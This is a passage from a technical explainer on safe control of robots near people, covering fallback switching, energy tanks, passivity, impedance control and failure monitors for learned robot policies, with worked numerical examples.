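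Sitting down makes sense for a robot as heavy as Digit 5, which weighs 284 pounds (129 kg) (Koetsier, 2026, *Agility Launches Digit 5*). Lowering its centre of mass by half a metre would remove about 630 J of potential energy, roughly what a 13 kg toolbox gains when lifted 5 m. A seated robot also relies much less on its balance controller. However, sitting down takes time and clear space, so standing still may be better when a person appears within arm's reach.

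Koetsier describes a three-layer safety system that detects people with AI, warns them with lights and sounds, and has an independent safety controller as a backup. Agility said the onboard safety computer in earlier models was there to step in when the main control system had a software bug or made a bad decision. That separation is valuable, but if the safety controller relies only on the AI detector to locate people, it can't respond to someone the detector has missed.

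All of this is the company's description. In *Scientists Create New Humanoid Robot That Flinches in Fear*, Tangermann (2026) describes an Agility promotional video in which the robot drops down when a person comes round a corner. The video shows that the robot can perform the manoeuvre, but not how often it overlooks a person or whether it still sits down safely with a 50-pound load on a slippery floor.

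Experience with earlier models helps only partly. Claims Journal's *Agility Unveils Humanoid That Can Work Safely Alongside People* (2026) notes that they had to operate behind physical barriers, so their working hours provide little evidence about avoiding people in the open. An earlier Digit apparently passed a safety inspection in November 2025, but it was a different robot from the new one and did a different job. The new design had not yet been certified when NVIDIA, which supplies its safety computer, described plans to check the software before "final third-party certification". Koetsier expects early access in mid-2027.

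### The Simplex architecture

Having several fallbacks raises the question of when to use them. The Simplex architecture from the first section answers it with a precise rule, which is to switch while the verified fallback can still succeed. In each control cycle:

1. The nominal controller proposes a command. The fallback stays ready with one of its own.
2. The monitor works out every state the robot could reach before the next check if it followed the proposal, allowing for disturbances and for the person's movement.
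3. If the fallback could bring the robot to safety from all of those states, the proposal goes to the motors.
4. Otherwise the fallback takes over and heads for the safe state.

If the fallback can recover the robot now, and the robot accepts only commands that leave it able to recover at the next check, then repeating the check keeps it from ever reaching a state where recovery is impossible. This safety argument holds regardless of how good the nominal controller is, but it assumes that the fallback can recover from the initial state, that disturbances stay within their assumed bounds, and that the fallback performs as its designers verified.

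The states in step 3 usually form a smaller set than the recoverable set, because a better controller might recover from further out than the installed fallback can. A gentler fallback must therefore act sooner. With the soft braking that keeps coffee in the mug, the bench arm would have to switch at 2.36 m.

A slow monitor also increases the switching distance. Suppose a learned monitor produces a judgement only every 0.2 s, in addition to the arm's usual delay. The arm and the person approach each other at a combined 2.6 m/s, so they can close another 0.52 m before the monitor reacts, and the switching distance with full braking grows from 0.68 to 1.20 m. A check every 0.01 s would add less than 3 cm. This is a good reason to leave the distance check to a small, fast program and use the learned monitor for things that change more slowly, such as an unfamiliar workpiece.

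### Switching between several fallbacks

Ju, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Continue, Abort, or Fall*, apply a learned version of this idea to humanoids doing flips. Their system can finish the flip, abort it and land on its feet, or fall in a way that protects its head and hands. They give each of the first two behaviours a viability score, an estimate of

V = P(no fall within the next H control steps | current state, this behaviour).

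Conditioning on the behaviour matters because a single danger score for the state would hide the differences between behaviours. A robot in mid-air may be certain to fall if it continues the flip, yet have a good chance of landing upright if it aborts.

Under the switching rule, the robot chooses the most ambitious behaviour that still looks viable. It continues while the score for finishing stays above 0.2. Below that, it aborts if the score for aborting exceeds 0.87, and otherwise it falls protectively. If an abort starts to fail, the robot can still switch to the protective fall.

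The system continues at a score of 0.25 because Ju and colleagues chose the threshold empirically, to keep the false alarm rate at or below 1 percent on runs that would have stayed stable. A higher threshold would give the abort more time but interrupt more good flips. Their choice is reasonable for a robot alone in a laboratory. The threshold should be much higher when somebody is standing nearby, because a spoiled flip matters much less than that person's safety.

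Their simulations show why one fallback may not be enough. With random variations at four times the base scale, the flip succeeded in 15 percent of runs and the robot hit its head in 62 percent. With the abort policy, the robot ended upright in 62 percent of runs and hit its head in 17 percent. The protective fall reduced head contact to 4 percent but ruled out ending upright.

Ju and colleagues also tried replacing the separate policies and the switching between them with a single network. They penalised one version for damage during training and trained others to imitate the switching system. The separate policies did better than the best single network on both completed flips and head impacts. This supports keeping the fallback separate for performance as well as easier verification, though it doesn't prove that a single network could never match the separate policies.

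Unlike classical Simplex, the system comes with no proof, because both the fallbacks and the monitor are learned. Their training therefore has to cover the right situations. Ju and colleagues trained the abort policy on states saved partway through disturbed flips. For the monitor, starting the simulated runs from the states where each policy actually takes over affected the switching decisions more than network architecture, length of sensor history and choice of sensors combined. Testing a fallback only from a calm starting position may miss the states in which it will have to act.

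### How early to switch

Switching earlier gives the fallback more time but causes more false alarms. Meng and colleagues measured this trade-off for SafeFall's fall detector by changing which part of each fall counted as "falling" during training. One version gave 0.29 s of warning before impact and wrongly flagged 0.04 percent of stable states. Another gave 0.70 s and flagged 0.16 percent. Their preferred version was in between, at 0.41 s and 0.06 percent.

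Even these small percentages could matter, because the detector runs 50 times a second. If errors were spread evenly, a rate of 0.06 percent would mean one false alarm about every 33 seconds, and each would make the robot drop to the floor unnecessarily. The errors probably cluster in violent movements, and the detector raised no false alarms when the researchers gave the real robot pushes from which it could recover. Still, a designer should convert a rate per state into a rate per hour before accepting it.

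Requiring several detections in a row can filter out isolated errors. At 50 Hz, the third consecutive detection comes 0.04 s after the first, which delays the switch by about a tenth of the 0.41 s available. For the bench arm at 1.0 m/s, the same delay would add about 0.10 m to the required separation. The robot has time to wait for confirmation only if the switching distance already includes this delay.

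### Handing control back

The robot needs a separate rule for when to leave the fallback. Suppose the bench arm stops whenever its distance and speed violate the bound, and resumes whenever they satisfy it. If a person is standing 0.5 m away, the arm stops, but a motionless arm needs only 0.16 m of separation, so it satisfies the bound and immediately starts moving again. It accelerates past 0.69 m/s, violates the bound and brakes. This repeats for as long as the person stays there.

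The usual remedy for repeated switching is hysteresis, a stricter condition for returning to normal operation than for leaving it. The arm might stop when the person comes within 0.68 m and resume only when they have been at least 0.90 m away for a second. It then won't repeatedly start and stop because the person shifts their weight or the distance sensor is off by 2 cm. Rapid switching between two controllers can also destabilise a robot that either controller would keep stable alone.

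Hysteresis reduces the arm's working time. A person who settles at 0.8 m would keep the arm idle indefinitely, although full speed is within the bound at that distance. A shorter waiting time or a narrower gap would reduce the idle time, as would slowing the arm gradually instead of stopping it.

The system should check more than distance before it returns control to the nominal controller. While the arm stood still, the person may have moved the part it was about to pick up. The nominal controller's target may also have kept moving, in which case the arm would lunge to catch up. The system should therefore clear old commands, take fresh measurements, and start the nominal controller from the arm's actual position at low speed. The monitor should also confirm that whatever triggered the fallback has gone. If a camera failed, a few good frames are weak evidence that it has recovered.

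Whether control can return automatically depends on what triggered the fallback. SEVI, the USB-plugging robot, returns control automatically, which is fine for a doubtful movement that lasts a second. The humanoid cell in *Toward Certified Functional Safety for Industrial Humanoid Robots* latches every stop until someone clears the light curtain or releases the emergency button and then acknowledges the stop at a control panel. This is in line with the rule that machines should not restart by themselves after an emergency stop. Ju and colleagues never return control during a flip, because there is no time to resume the flip after aborting it.

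### When the fallback causes the harm

On 2 October 2023, a human-driven car hit a pedestrian in San Francisco and threw her into the path of a driverless Cruise car. The Cruise car braked, hit her and stopped. It then began to pull over with her underneath. According to the investigation Cruise commissioned from the law firm Quinn Emanuel, it dragged her about 20 feet (6 m) and reached 7.7 mph.

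The car's fallback was to pull over. In its recall report to the US road safety regulator NHTSA, Cruise said the software had mistaken the impact for a side collision and could make a car leave the traffic lane when it would be better to stay put. The recall covered 950 vehicles. Cruise estimated that without the correction, a similar collision with a risk of serious injury could recur once every 10 million to 100 million miles.

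Moving out of traffic is sensible after a scraped door, but it is safe only if nobody is under or against the car, and a collision gives reason to doubt that. Standing still depends on much weaker assumptions. A better switching rule would have required positive evidence that the surroundings were clear before the car moved again. Without that evidence, the car should have stayed still and called for help, even though blocking a lane is also risky.

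The car had already reached a fairly safe state by stopping, but it then left that state because the system treated stopping as a step towards a better one. This failure differs from switching too late. Simplex alone would not have prevented it, because its guarantee covers only the hazards in its model. A car using a fallback that designers had verified for avoiding traffic could still drag a person who was missing from that model.

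### When to ask a person

A person can often resolve what a robot can't, such as whether a strange object on the bench is rubbish or someone's lunch. But a person takes seconds to answer a question, and the bench arm needs to stop in 0.3 s. The robot should therefore first reach a state it can hold, and then ask. A drone also has to allow for the battery it uses while waiting, and a car for the danger of staying where it has stopped.

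Letting a person stop the robot is a separate function that doesn't require the robot to detect anything. Koetsier (2026), in *Agility Robotics Wants To Make 500 Humanoid Robots Safe, Not Just One*, describes a pendant that lets a manager halt a Digit 5 immediately. The pendant adds useful protection against hazards that a person sees and the robot doesn't detect, but only if somebody is watching.

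Asking for help can fail when many robots need it at once. On 20 December 2025, a power cut darkened traffic lights across much of San Francisco, and Waymo's driverless cars stalled at junctions. Waymo said in its account of the outage that its cars treat a dark signal as a four-way stop but sometimes ask a remote worker to confirm. The cars crossed more than 7,000 dark signals that day, but the outage caused a spike in confirmation requests, and the backlog delayed answers and added to the congestion.

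Enough workers for ordinary days may be too few when an event confuses the whole fleet at once. Suppose 400 cars each need confirmation at a dark traffic signal after every two minutes of driving, and 30 workers take 15 s per answer. (These figures are illustrative, not Waymo's.) Without delays, the cars would need 200 answers a minute, but the workers can give only 120, so each car waits an average of about 80 s at every dark signal. If each car asked only once an hour, the same workers would have almost no queue.

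Waiting in place was cautious for each car, but the stationary cars blocked streets that other drivers and emergency crews needed. A request for help should have a time limit, after which the car acts without an answer, such as by treating the junction as a four-way stop if it is clearly empty, or by parking before it. Waymo said it had introduced the confirmation requests out of caution during its early deployment. After the outage, it began adapting them to its larger fleet and giving the cars information about power cuts so that they could proceed more decisively.

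## Damping and energy limits in the control loop

A fallback helps only after a monitor has detected a problem. Engineers also build limits into the fastest control loop, and these limits apply to every movement, whether or not anything has gone wrong. Most of them restrict energy, because collisions need energy to do damage and vibrations need it to grow.

### Damping

A damper pushes against motion with a force proportional to speed, F = −b × v. Newton's second law then gives m dv/dt = −bv, so the speed decays as

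v(t) = v₀ e^(−bt/m).

The ratio m/b is the time constant, the time the speed takes to fall to about 37 percent of its starting value. With b = 50 N·s/m, the 5 kg bench arm has a time constant of 0.1 s. The arm coasts a total distance of v₀m/b, which is 0.1 m for a starting speed v₀ of 1.0 m/s.

With damping of 50 N·s/m, a 5 kg arm moving at 1 m/s travels 0.1 m, the same distance it needs to stop when braking at a constant 5 m/s². The damping force is greatest at the start and fades as the arm slows, so the arm is still moving at 0.14 m/s after 0.2 s, when constant braking would have stopped it. The damper also needs 50 N at the start, while constant braking needs only 25 N. If the motors can't exceed 25 N, the damped arm travels 0.125 m.

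Damping also limits the speed that a constant push can produce. If a faulty controller pushes the arm with 25 N, the arm speeds up only until the damper's force equals the push, at 0.5 m/s. This limit applies even if no monitor detects the fault, but only if the damper resists motion relative to the bench. Many controllers instead damp the difference between the arm's velocity and its target's velocity, which improves tracking but drives the arm forward whenever the target moves faster than the arm.

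Heavy damping slows the arm when it needs to back away. If the arm has trapped a hand and must retreat 10 cm with 25 N of available force, the move takes 0.20 s without damping, 0.29 s with b = 50 and 0.83 s with b = 200. The person can't easily push the arm away either, since moving it at 0.5 m/s against b = 200 takes 100 N.

### Softness and accuracy

A damper has no preferred position, so it can't hold a part in place. Impedance control adds a spring. Its formula has the same form as the humanoid's joint-torque formula above, with force F and position x in place of torque and angle:

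F = K(x* − x) − bv,

where x* is the target position and K the stiffness. The arm then behaves roughly as though a spring and damper of the designer's choosing connected it to the target. Hogan, in *Impedance Control* (1985), argued that a robot handling an object can't be treated as an isolated system, and that controlling position or force alone is therefore inadequate. The controller also has to set how the arm responds when something pushes it.

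A higher K makes the arm more accurate but less gentle. The table shows how far the bench arm sags under a 1 kg part that its controller doesn't compensate for, and how hard it presses if an obstacle blocks it 5 cm short of its target.

| Stiffness | Sag under 1 kg | Force when blocked |
|---|---|---|
| 200 N/m | 4.9 cm | 10 N |
| 1,000 N/m | 1.0 cm | 50 N |
| 10,000 N/m | 0.1 cm | 500 N |

At the stiffest setting, the force is more than three times the 140 N clamping bound. A simple remedy is to limit how far the target can get ahead of the arm, since at 10,000 N/m a gap of 1.4 cm already produces 140 N.

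The right amount of damping depends on the stiffness of the spring. With b = 50, the bench arm returning from a knock overshoots by about 2 percent of the displacement at 200 N/m, 30 percent at 1,000 N/m, and 70 percent at 10,000 N/m. A controller that changes its stiffness during a task should therefore usually change its damping as well.

Changing stiffness during a task can partly ease the trade-off between stiffness and compliance. The learned policy in *Imp-ACT* (2026) adjusts stiffness only along the arm's intended direction of motion and keeps the other two directions at 200 N/m, so the arm can push a plug into its socket and still yield sideways. The benefit also depends on when the robot softens. In *Co-DRIS* (2026), a ball-catching robot succeeded 89.3 percent of the time when it softened at the best moment, 85.3 percent when it softened too early and 83.3 percent when it never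 softened.

Impedance control needs joints that can deliver a commanded torque. According to *Neuro Inspired Robotics* (2026), most learned policies run on position-controlled arms, which need the reverse, admittance control. A sensor measures the contact force, and the controller moves the position target in response.

Low stiffness settings don't guarantee that a robot will yield when pushed, because its policy can counteract them. If someone pushes the arm aside, a policy that detects the error can move its target further the other way until the arm comes back. *Tune to Learn* (2026) measured this by pushing on robots and recording how far they gave way. One policy's actuators were 32 times less stiff than another's, yet its overall behaviour was about five times stiffer. Designers should therefore measure stiffness with the policy running.

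### Passivity

An arm can be stable in free air and start to shake when it touches something. Hogan's MIT lecture notes, *Interaction Stability*, give the example of a controller with integral action, which keeps increasing its force while a position error lasts. Suppose the arm has mass m, damping b, stiffness k and integral gain g. The standard stability test for this system requires m < bk/g. With b = 50 N·s/m, k = 1,000 N/m and g = 8,000 N/(m·s), the limit is 6.25 kg. A 5 kg arm with these settings is stable alone or with a 1 kg part, but becomes unstable when it picks up a 2 kg part.

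The part is a lump of metal with no energy source, so the energy in the growing vibration must come from the controller. Passivity rules this out. For a robot in contact with something, it means that

V(t) − V(0) ≤ ∫ F v dt.

V is the robot's stored energy, F is the force its surroundings apply to it, and v is the velocity at the contact. The integral of F·v over time is the energy that has entered through the contact, and the stored energy can't rise by more than that.

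When a passive robot touches a passive object, energy leaving one enters the other, so the total they store can't rise and a vibration can't keep growing. This holds whether the object is a sponge, a steel plate or a swinging door, so no model of it is needed. Califano, Rashad and colleagues (2022) add the converse in *On the use of energy tanks for robotic systems*. For any robot that isn't passive, one can construct a passive object that makes it unstable.

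People complicate passivity analysis because their muscles supply energy. The theory can allow for an operator who is somewhat short of passive, but the robot then needs extra damping. However, *Necessary and Sufficient Conditions for Passivity of Velocity-Sourced Impedance Control* (2019) found that physical damping could violate passivity in an actuator with an integral controller and a spring between its motor and joint.

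The bigger objection is that a passive robot can still hurt someone. If the bench arm loses power while moving at 1.0 m/s, it is passive but still carries 2.5 J into whatever it hits. Califano and colleagues call it naive to think that safety requires passivity. Passivity prevents one dangerous failure, a controller that feeds energy into a vibration, but determining how much energy a particular body part can take requires the contact limits from the risk assessment.

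### How sampling adds energy

An ideal spring with a damper is passive, but a computer only approximates one. It reads the position, computes a force and holds that force until the next reading. Suppose the bench arm moves at 0.1 m/s into a simulated spring of 10,000 N/m, and the computer reads the position every 10 ms. The arm travels 1 mm between readings, so the force is off by an average of 5 N. It is too weak while the arm compresses the spring and too strong while the spring pushes the arm back. If the arm moves 1 cm in and 1 cm back out, it gains about 0.1 J.

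This acts like negative damping, so the arm needs enough real damping to absorb the extra energy. Colgate and Schenkel worked out how much in the 1990s, and Roberts, Moore and Colgate, in *A New Expression for the Passivity Bound* (2024), gave a more rigorous proof and a simpler form of the general result. For a simulated spring and damper, the condition is

b > KT/2 + |B|,

where b is the physical damping in the mechanism, K the simulated stiffness, T the time between readings and B the simulated damping. With K = 10,000 N/m, the term KT/2 is 5 N·s/m at 1 ms and 50 N·s/m at 10 ms.

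If the bench arm's 50 N·s/m of damping comes from physical friction, the arm easily meets the bound at 1 ms but just fails at 10 ms, where b equals the bound and has to exceed it. If the damping comes from software, it belongs in B, and the mechanism would need more than 55 N·s/m of physical damping even at 1 ms. Software damping increases the physical damping required because the computer estimates velocity from two past positions. In a fast enough vibration, that estimate is so late that the force pushes with the motion.

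Delay makes the requirement stricter. One extra sampling period of delay in the general formula triples the KT/2 term, to 15 N·s/m at 1 ms. The analysis covers only one axis and omits noise, nonlinearity and the dynamics of sensors and amplifiers, so a designer should leave a margin.

The condition also explains why a learned policy should choose the stiffness of the simulated spring and leave a fast loop to compute the force. With 50 N·s/m of physical damping, a 1 kHz loop could in theory support a stiffness of 100,000 N/m, but a 30 Hz policy could support only 3,000 N/m. Admittance control has a similar restriction. *Force/Torque-Based Kinematic Adaptation for Robotic Manipulation Tasks* (2026) notes that a sampled admittance controller pressing on a stiff surface is passive only if its simulated mass is large enough for the contact stiffness and the control period, which limits how light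 the arm can be made to feel.

### Energy tanks

Raising the stiffness also adds energy. If the bench arm is 5 cm from its target and the controller raises K from 200 to 1,000 N/m, the energy in the simulated spring grows by ½ × 800 × 0.05² = 1 J. Nothing outside the robot supplied that energy. Lowering the stiffness only removes energy, so an arm can always soften without breaking passivity. If the arm waits until it is 1 cm from the target to stiffen again, the same increase in K adds only 0.04 J.

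An energy tank keeps account of such costs. It is a number in the controller's memory that records how much energy the controller may still put into the robot. In the basic version that Califano and colleagues describe:

1. The designer gives the tank an initial amount of energy.
2. In each cycle, the controller proposes a force. Force times velocity gives the power it would deliver, and the tank loses that amount.
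3. When the force opposes the motion, power flows back and the tank gains energy.
4. If the tank falls below a small reserve, the software scales any command that would draw more energy down to zero. It still allows commands that return energy, such as braking.

Many versions of the energy tank reduce the command gradually, because an abrupt cut-off can make the motors chatter. Every joule the controller adds comes out of the tank, so the robot and tank together stay passive whatever command the controller outputs, whether it is a hand-written program or a neural network.

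The tank also limits speed. *Energy Tank-based Control Framework for Satisfying the ISO/TS 15066 Constraint* (2023) shows that in free motion the kinetic energy can't exceed its initial value plus the usable energy in the tank. If the bench arm starts from rest with 1 J in the tank, then ½ × 5 × v² ≤ 1, and its speed can't exceed about 0.63 m/s. If the arm is already moving at 1.0 m/s when it receives a full 1 J tank, it could reach 1.18 m/s.

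A person who pushes the arm with 50 N over 10 cm does 5 J of work, and if the tank stores that energy, the controller can use it later. Designers therefore often cap the stored energy and discard any excess. They may also limit the power leaving the tank, since a basic tank could release its energy in a short burst, as Califano and colleagues warn.

Like damping, neither measure limits a steady squeeze, because a motionless arm delivers no power and so draws nothing from the tank.

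Someone also has to choose the tank's size, because the theory doesn't determine it. The contact limits calculated earlier allow the arm 0.36 m/s where it could clamp a forearm and 1.34 m/s where the forearm can recoil. Those speeds correspond to 0.32 J and 4.5 J, a fourteenfold range that depends on where the person might be standing. *Learning passive policies with virtual energy tanks in robotics* (2023) uses the term "task energy" for the least energy the tank must hold for the robot to finish the task passively. Reaching the arm's normal 1.0 m/s takes 2.5 J, so near the bench surface no tank size allows both that speed and the clamping limit.

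An energy tank that is too small can leave the arm stuck partway through a job. Califano and colleagues describe a supervisor, a higher-level program that adds energy to the tank when the task requires it. This is practical, but safety then depends on the refill rule, since a 1 J tank refilled on request does little to restrain the arm.

### Capping energy towards a person

Another option is to cap the robot's kinetic energy directly. Califano, Logmans and Roozing (2024), in *Limiting Kinetic Energy through Control Barrier Functions*, do this with a control barrier function (CBF), a function of the state whose rate of change the controller constrains so that the robot never leaves the safe set. For an arm moving along a line without outside forces, the constraint is

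Fv ≤ γ(E_max − ½mv²),

where E_max is the cap and γ sets how sharply the filter acts near it. With a 1 J cap and γ = 10 per second, the bench arm may push itself forward with up to 26 N at 0.3 m/s but only 1.7 N at 0.6 m/s. The filter in effect adds damping as the arm nears the cap, whatever the nominal controller does. Unlike a tank, the cap doesn't run out during a long job.

*ContactRL* (2025) placed a filter of this type between a learned policy and a UR3e arm, with an empirically chosen cap of 0.30 J. It assumed a moving mass of 0.93 kg, which permits speeds up to 0.80 m/s. That mass seems low, since the gripper alone weighs about that much. Underestimating the mass lets the arm exceed the cap. If the effective mass at the contact were 3 kg, the arm would carry nearly 1 J at the same speed.

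A cap on total energy also slows movements that pose no danger, including retreat. Zanella, Roozing and Califano (2026), in *Safe and Effective Physical Human-Robot Interaction via Directional Kinetic Energy Limitation*, count only the energy of motion towards an expected contact:

E = ½ m_d × max(v_d, 0)².

Here v_d is the robot's speed towards the person and m_d is its effective mass in that direction. When the robot moves away, v_d is negative and the counted energy is zero, so the limit never restricts that motion.

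Researchers tested a 0.05 J energy cap on a Franka Panda arm reaching for a target. The arm peaked at 0.61 m/s with no cap, 0.14 m/s when the cap applied to its total energy, and 0.56 m/s when it applied only to energy in one direction, which the researchers fixed in advance. But in the directional test, the arm's total energy reached 1.56 J, about 31 times the cap. If a person were somewhere other than expected, much of that energy could go into the collision. The researchers recommend capping total energy when the direction is unknown.

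In a separate test, the arm pressed against a soft object in one trial with a 0.25 J cap and one without. The estimated peak force was 10.3 N with the cap and 13.4 N without it. A steady force of about 9 N remained in both trials.

### Energy limits on learned policies

Energy tanks suit learned policies because the energy accounting doesn't depend on how the policy works. Zhang, Solak and colleagues (2025), in *Passivity-Centric Safe Reinforcement Learning for Contact-Rich Robotic Tasks*, trained policies to navigate a maze by touch while choosing a stiffness between 300 and 1,000 N/m. They used energy limits both as constraints during training and as a filter afterwards. They left the filter off during training because it would have corrected wasteful actions before the policy could learn from them.

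The trained policies solved the maze in 99 percent of simulated tests with an 8 J energy limit and in 91 percent with a 4 J limit. Adding a 0.7 W power limit to the 8 J version cut success to 62 percent, with a standard deviation of 40 percentage points between training runs. A policy trained without energy limits solved the maze every time in tests without energy checks, but consistently broke the power limit in tests with them.

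When the tank is empty, their filter intervenes more gently than the basic version. It stops the stiffness from rising and leaves an ordinary impedance controller running, so the arm can continue at its current stiffness. On a real arm, each policy trained with energy limits succeeded in all three of its runs. The policy trained without them failed in one of three runs because it pressed too hard at a turn. Three runs per policy are too few to establish a difference in reliability.

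*PaCo-VLA* (Cao, Li and You, 2026) applies the idea to a vision-language-action model (VLA). The VLA identifies the object and the stage of the task, and proposes a simulated mass, damping and stiffness. A shield running at 250 Hz first clips these values to fixed ranges. It then raises the damping, or reduces a sudden increase in mass, until a passivity condition holds. Finally, it draws the energy for any remaining increase in mass or stiffness from an energy tank, and applies only the fraction of the increase that the tank can supply energy for.

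With the shield correcting them, none of 1,000 deliberately bad proposals led to a passivity violation, compared with 50.5 percent without the correction. The shield enforces passivity by construction, so this test mainly confirms that the software works as designed. In 90 trials of plugging in a real connector, the full system succeeded in 27 of 30, an energy-tank controller without the vision-language-action model (VLA) in 18 of 30, and a shielded controller without the VLA's scene understanding in 11 of 30.

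Their results also show that passivity doesn't guarantee safety. In 192 simulated connector trials, the full system never violated passivity, but it stayed within all its limits in only 95.3 percent. The other nine or so trials must have exceeded the force or torque limits. The plain energy-tank controller stayed within its limits in 99.5 percent of trials but completed fewer insertions. Cao and colleagues state that passivity doesn't limit peak force, and their robot has a separate monitor that slows it at 15 N of sideways force and stops it at 25 N.

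### Softening as uncertainty rises

A robot can also vary its stiffness with its uncertainty about what to do. If its estimate of a part's position is off by 1 cm, a stiff arm forces the part against the edge of its slot, while a soft arm lets the slot guide the part in. *A Unified Framework for Probabilistic Dynamic-, Trajectory- and Vision-based Virtual Fixtures* (2025) bases stiffness on the precision matrix, the inverse of the covariance matrix that describes the uncertainty. In the simplest version, a direction with ten times the standard deviation gets a hundredth of the stiffness, within fixed limits.

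*Generative Action-Chunk Sampling for Adaptive Stiffness Control in Physical Human-Robot Collaboration* (Otake, Hartmann and colleagues, 2026) uses the policy's own uncertainty to set the stiffness of a robot arm. A person and a Franka arm lift a light box together, and the person then pushes the box in one of four directions. About every 0.13 s, the policy generates ten possible continuations of the movement. The arm softens and lets the person lead when these continuations diverge, and stiffens and helps when they are similar. The stiffness of the first joint ranges from 70 to 300 N·m/rad.

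The adaptive arm moved the box correctly in 57 of 60 trials, compared with 50 for the same policy with a fixed, medium stiffness and 41 for a policy that generates only one continuation. Most of the benefit over fixed stiffness came from forward movements, where successes rose from 10 to 14 out of 15. The evidence is limited because the first author was the only human partner in both the demonstrations and the tests. Otake and colleagues also acknowledge that the wider range of stiffness may account for part of the gain.

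This design suits cooperation better than collision protection. The software smooths the disagreement signal over more than a second, and a full change of stiffness then takes at least another 0.4 s. That is too slow for the bench arm, which needs to stop within 0.3 s. As the controller lowers the stiffness, it also lowers the first joint's damping from 40 to 7 N·m·s/rad, which makes the arm easier to guide but lets it swing more freely. When Cao and colleagues' shield receives no valid proposal, it lowers the stiffness but raises the damping, which is better for an arm that needs to settle.

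Stiffening is sometimes a better response than softening. *Intent-guided Adaptive Stiffening for Visuomotor Policies under Unknown Resistance* (2026) presents a method that stiffens the arm when it meets resistance the policy didn't expect. That helps with a jammed drawer, but the same resistance could come from a person's arm. Near people, a robot should have good evidence about the cause before it pushes harder, and even then its force should have a fixed limit.

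Disagreement between samples also misses some kinds of uncertainty. Otake and colleagues say that their signal reflects alternative movements in the demonstrations and doesn't measure epistemic uncertainty. Given an unfamiliar object, the policy could generate ten similar continuations that are all wrong, and the arm would stiffen.

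## Measuring uncertainty and noticing unfamiliar conditions

Most monitors for learned policies compute a score from the robot's sensor readings, its planned actions or the activity inside its neural network, and raise an alarm when the score passes a threshold. The choice of score largely determines which failures a monitor can detect, and the threshold determines how often it raises false alarms.

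### Disagreement among an ensemble

Suppose the bench arm uses a neural network to estimate each part's weight from a camera image. Engineers could train five such networks on the same data from different random starting points. The networks give similar answers where training data are plentiful, but their answers tend to spread out where data are thin, because they depend more on the starting point. The monitor can use this spread as its score. For example, estimates of 0.9, 1.0, 1.0, 1.0 and 1.1 kg have a standard deviation of about 0.06 kg, while estimates of 0.4, 0.8, 1.0, 1.5 and 2.3 kg have one of about 0.65 kg.

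Lee and Har (2026), in *Perturbation-Based Epistemic Uncertainty for Failure Detection in Vision-Language-Action Models*, set out why the spread measures epistemic uncertainty. If a is the action and θ stands for a network's parameters, the total variance is

Var(a) = E[Var(a | θ)] + Var(E[a | θ]).

The first term is the average randomness within each network (aleatoric uncertainty), and the second is the variation between networks (epistemic uncertainty). Running one policy repeatedly with fresh random noise mostly measures aleatoric uncertainty.

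An ensemble of five networks takes about five times as much computation to train and run as one network. In *ATOM-CBF*, Yun and Azizan (2025) describe SCOD, a method that takes less computation because it needs only one trained network. It stores a compressed summary of how tightly the training data constrain the network's parameters, and gives a high uncertainty score when the output for a new input depends on parameters that the data constrain only weakly.

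Lee and Har avoid training an ensemble by making four copies of a VLA and adding small random changes to the copies' weights. They measure how much the actions from the original and the copies differ. Each decision still requires five sets of predictions. They report AUROC, the probability that a failed run has a higher disagreement score than a successful one, where 0.5 is no better than guessing. The method reached 0.96 when they moved objects in one set of simulated tasks but only 0.64 in another set, so disagreement is an unreliable signal for some kinds of change.

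### Distance from the training data

A monitor can also check whether the current situation resembles the training data. It usually compares embeddings, the lists of numbers in which a neural network encodes its input. One common measure is the squared Mahalanobis distance,

(f − μ)ᵀ Σ⁻¹ (f − μ),

where f is the new embedding, μ the average over the training data and Σ the covariance matrix. Dividing by the covariance accounts for how much each feature normally varies. If two unrelated features have standard deviations of 1 and 0.1, a shift of 0.5 adds 0.25 to the score for the first and 25 for the second.

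Another method, random network distillation, trains a network on familiar data to copy the outputs of a fixed network with random weights. The copies tend to be poor on unfamiliar inputs, so the copying error serves as a score of how unfamiliar an input is.

Distance scores can detect a fogged lens or a strange object even while the robot moves smoothly. But they can miss a failure in a familiar scene, and they respond to harmless novelty, such as a new tablecloth. *Failure Prediction at Runtime for Generative Robot Policies* (Römer, Kobras and colleagues, 2025) tested one method that measured the distance to clusters of familiar embeddings, and it raised false alarms in 76 percent of successful runs.

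### Prediction error

A world model predicts what the sensors will measure after an action, and the gap between prediction and measurement can serve as a score. For the bench arm, a simple physical model may be enough. Suppose the arm is set to lift a 1 kg aluminium part but picks up a steel one of the same size and colour. The model predicts that the force sensor in the wrist will read about 10 N, but it reads about 28 N because steel is nearly three times as dense.

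Prediction error reveals changes in weight, friction or contact that a camera can't show. It misses mistakes that go exactly as predicted, such as moving the wrong part smoothly. It is also available only after the action has begun. Seligmann, Gospodinov and colleagues (2026) add in *VLA-FAIL* that these methods need an extra trained model, and that they are noisy and take a lot of computation when they have to predict camera images.

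### Inconsistent plans

Most VLAs plan a short sequence of actions, carry out the first few and then plan again. If a plan has ten actions and the robot carries out five, the other five overlap with the start of the next plan. Seligmann and colleagues measure how much the two plans differ where they overlap. They divide this difference by the distance the gripper covers during the overlap, because a 2 cm disagreement matters more during a fine insertion than during a long reach.

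This score takes almost no extra computation because the robot has already computed both plans, but it doesn't apply to policies that output one action at a time. It works well when uncertainty makes the policy's movements jerky, but less well when the policy keeps retrying the same failed grasp, because those plans are consistent with each other. Seligmann and colleagues found that distance scores tend to do better in that case.

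An older method, STAC, samples many plans at each step and compares their distributions. *Can We Detect Failures Without Failure Data?* (Xu, Nguyen and colleagues, 2025) reports that STAC took 1.45 s per step with 256 samples, while the paper's own distance score took 0.04 s or less. In 1.45 s, the bench arm would travel almost 1.5 m at its normal speed.

### Features inside the policy

If engineers have examples of failure, they can train a small network called a probe to recognise failure from the policy's embeddings. *SAFE* (2025) takes this approach because embeddings from failing runs tended to lie in the same region even when the tasks differed. In simulation, its best probe reached an average AUROC of 0.78 on tasks it hadn't trained on, compared with 0.74 for the best alternative.

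The probe can detect missed grasps, dropped objects and frozen policies without sampling extra actions, but it may miss kinds of failure absent from its training data. Collecting that data also takes a lot of work. For the real-robot tests in *SAFE*, researchers recorded 30 successful and 30 failed runs of each of 13 tasks on a Franka arm.

Podolinsky, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Failure Prediction and Classification in Vision-Language-Action Models Via Calibrated Latent Probing*, timed several scores on a simulated benchmark, where the VLA itself took 54 ms to produce a plan:

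| Score | Time on a GPU | Time on a CPU |
|---|---|---|
| Probe from *SAFE* | 0.07 ms | 0.9 ms |
| Mahalanobis distance | 0.4 ms | 5 ms |
| Distance to the nearest stored examples | 13 ms | 369 ms |
| Consistency across sampled plans (STAC) | 21 ms | Not reported |

### Setting the threshold

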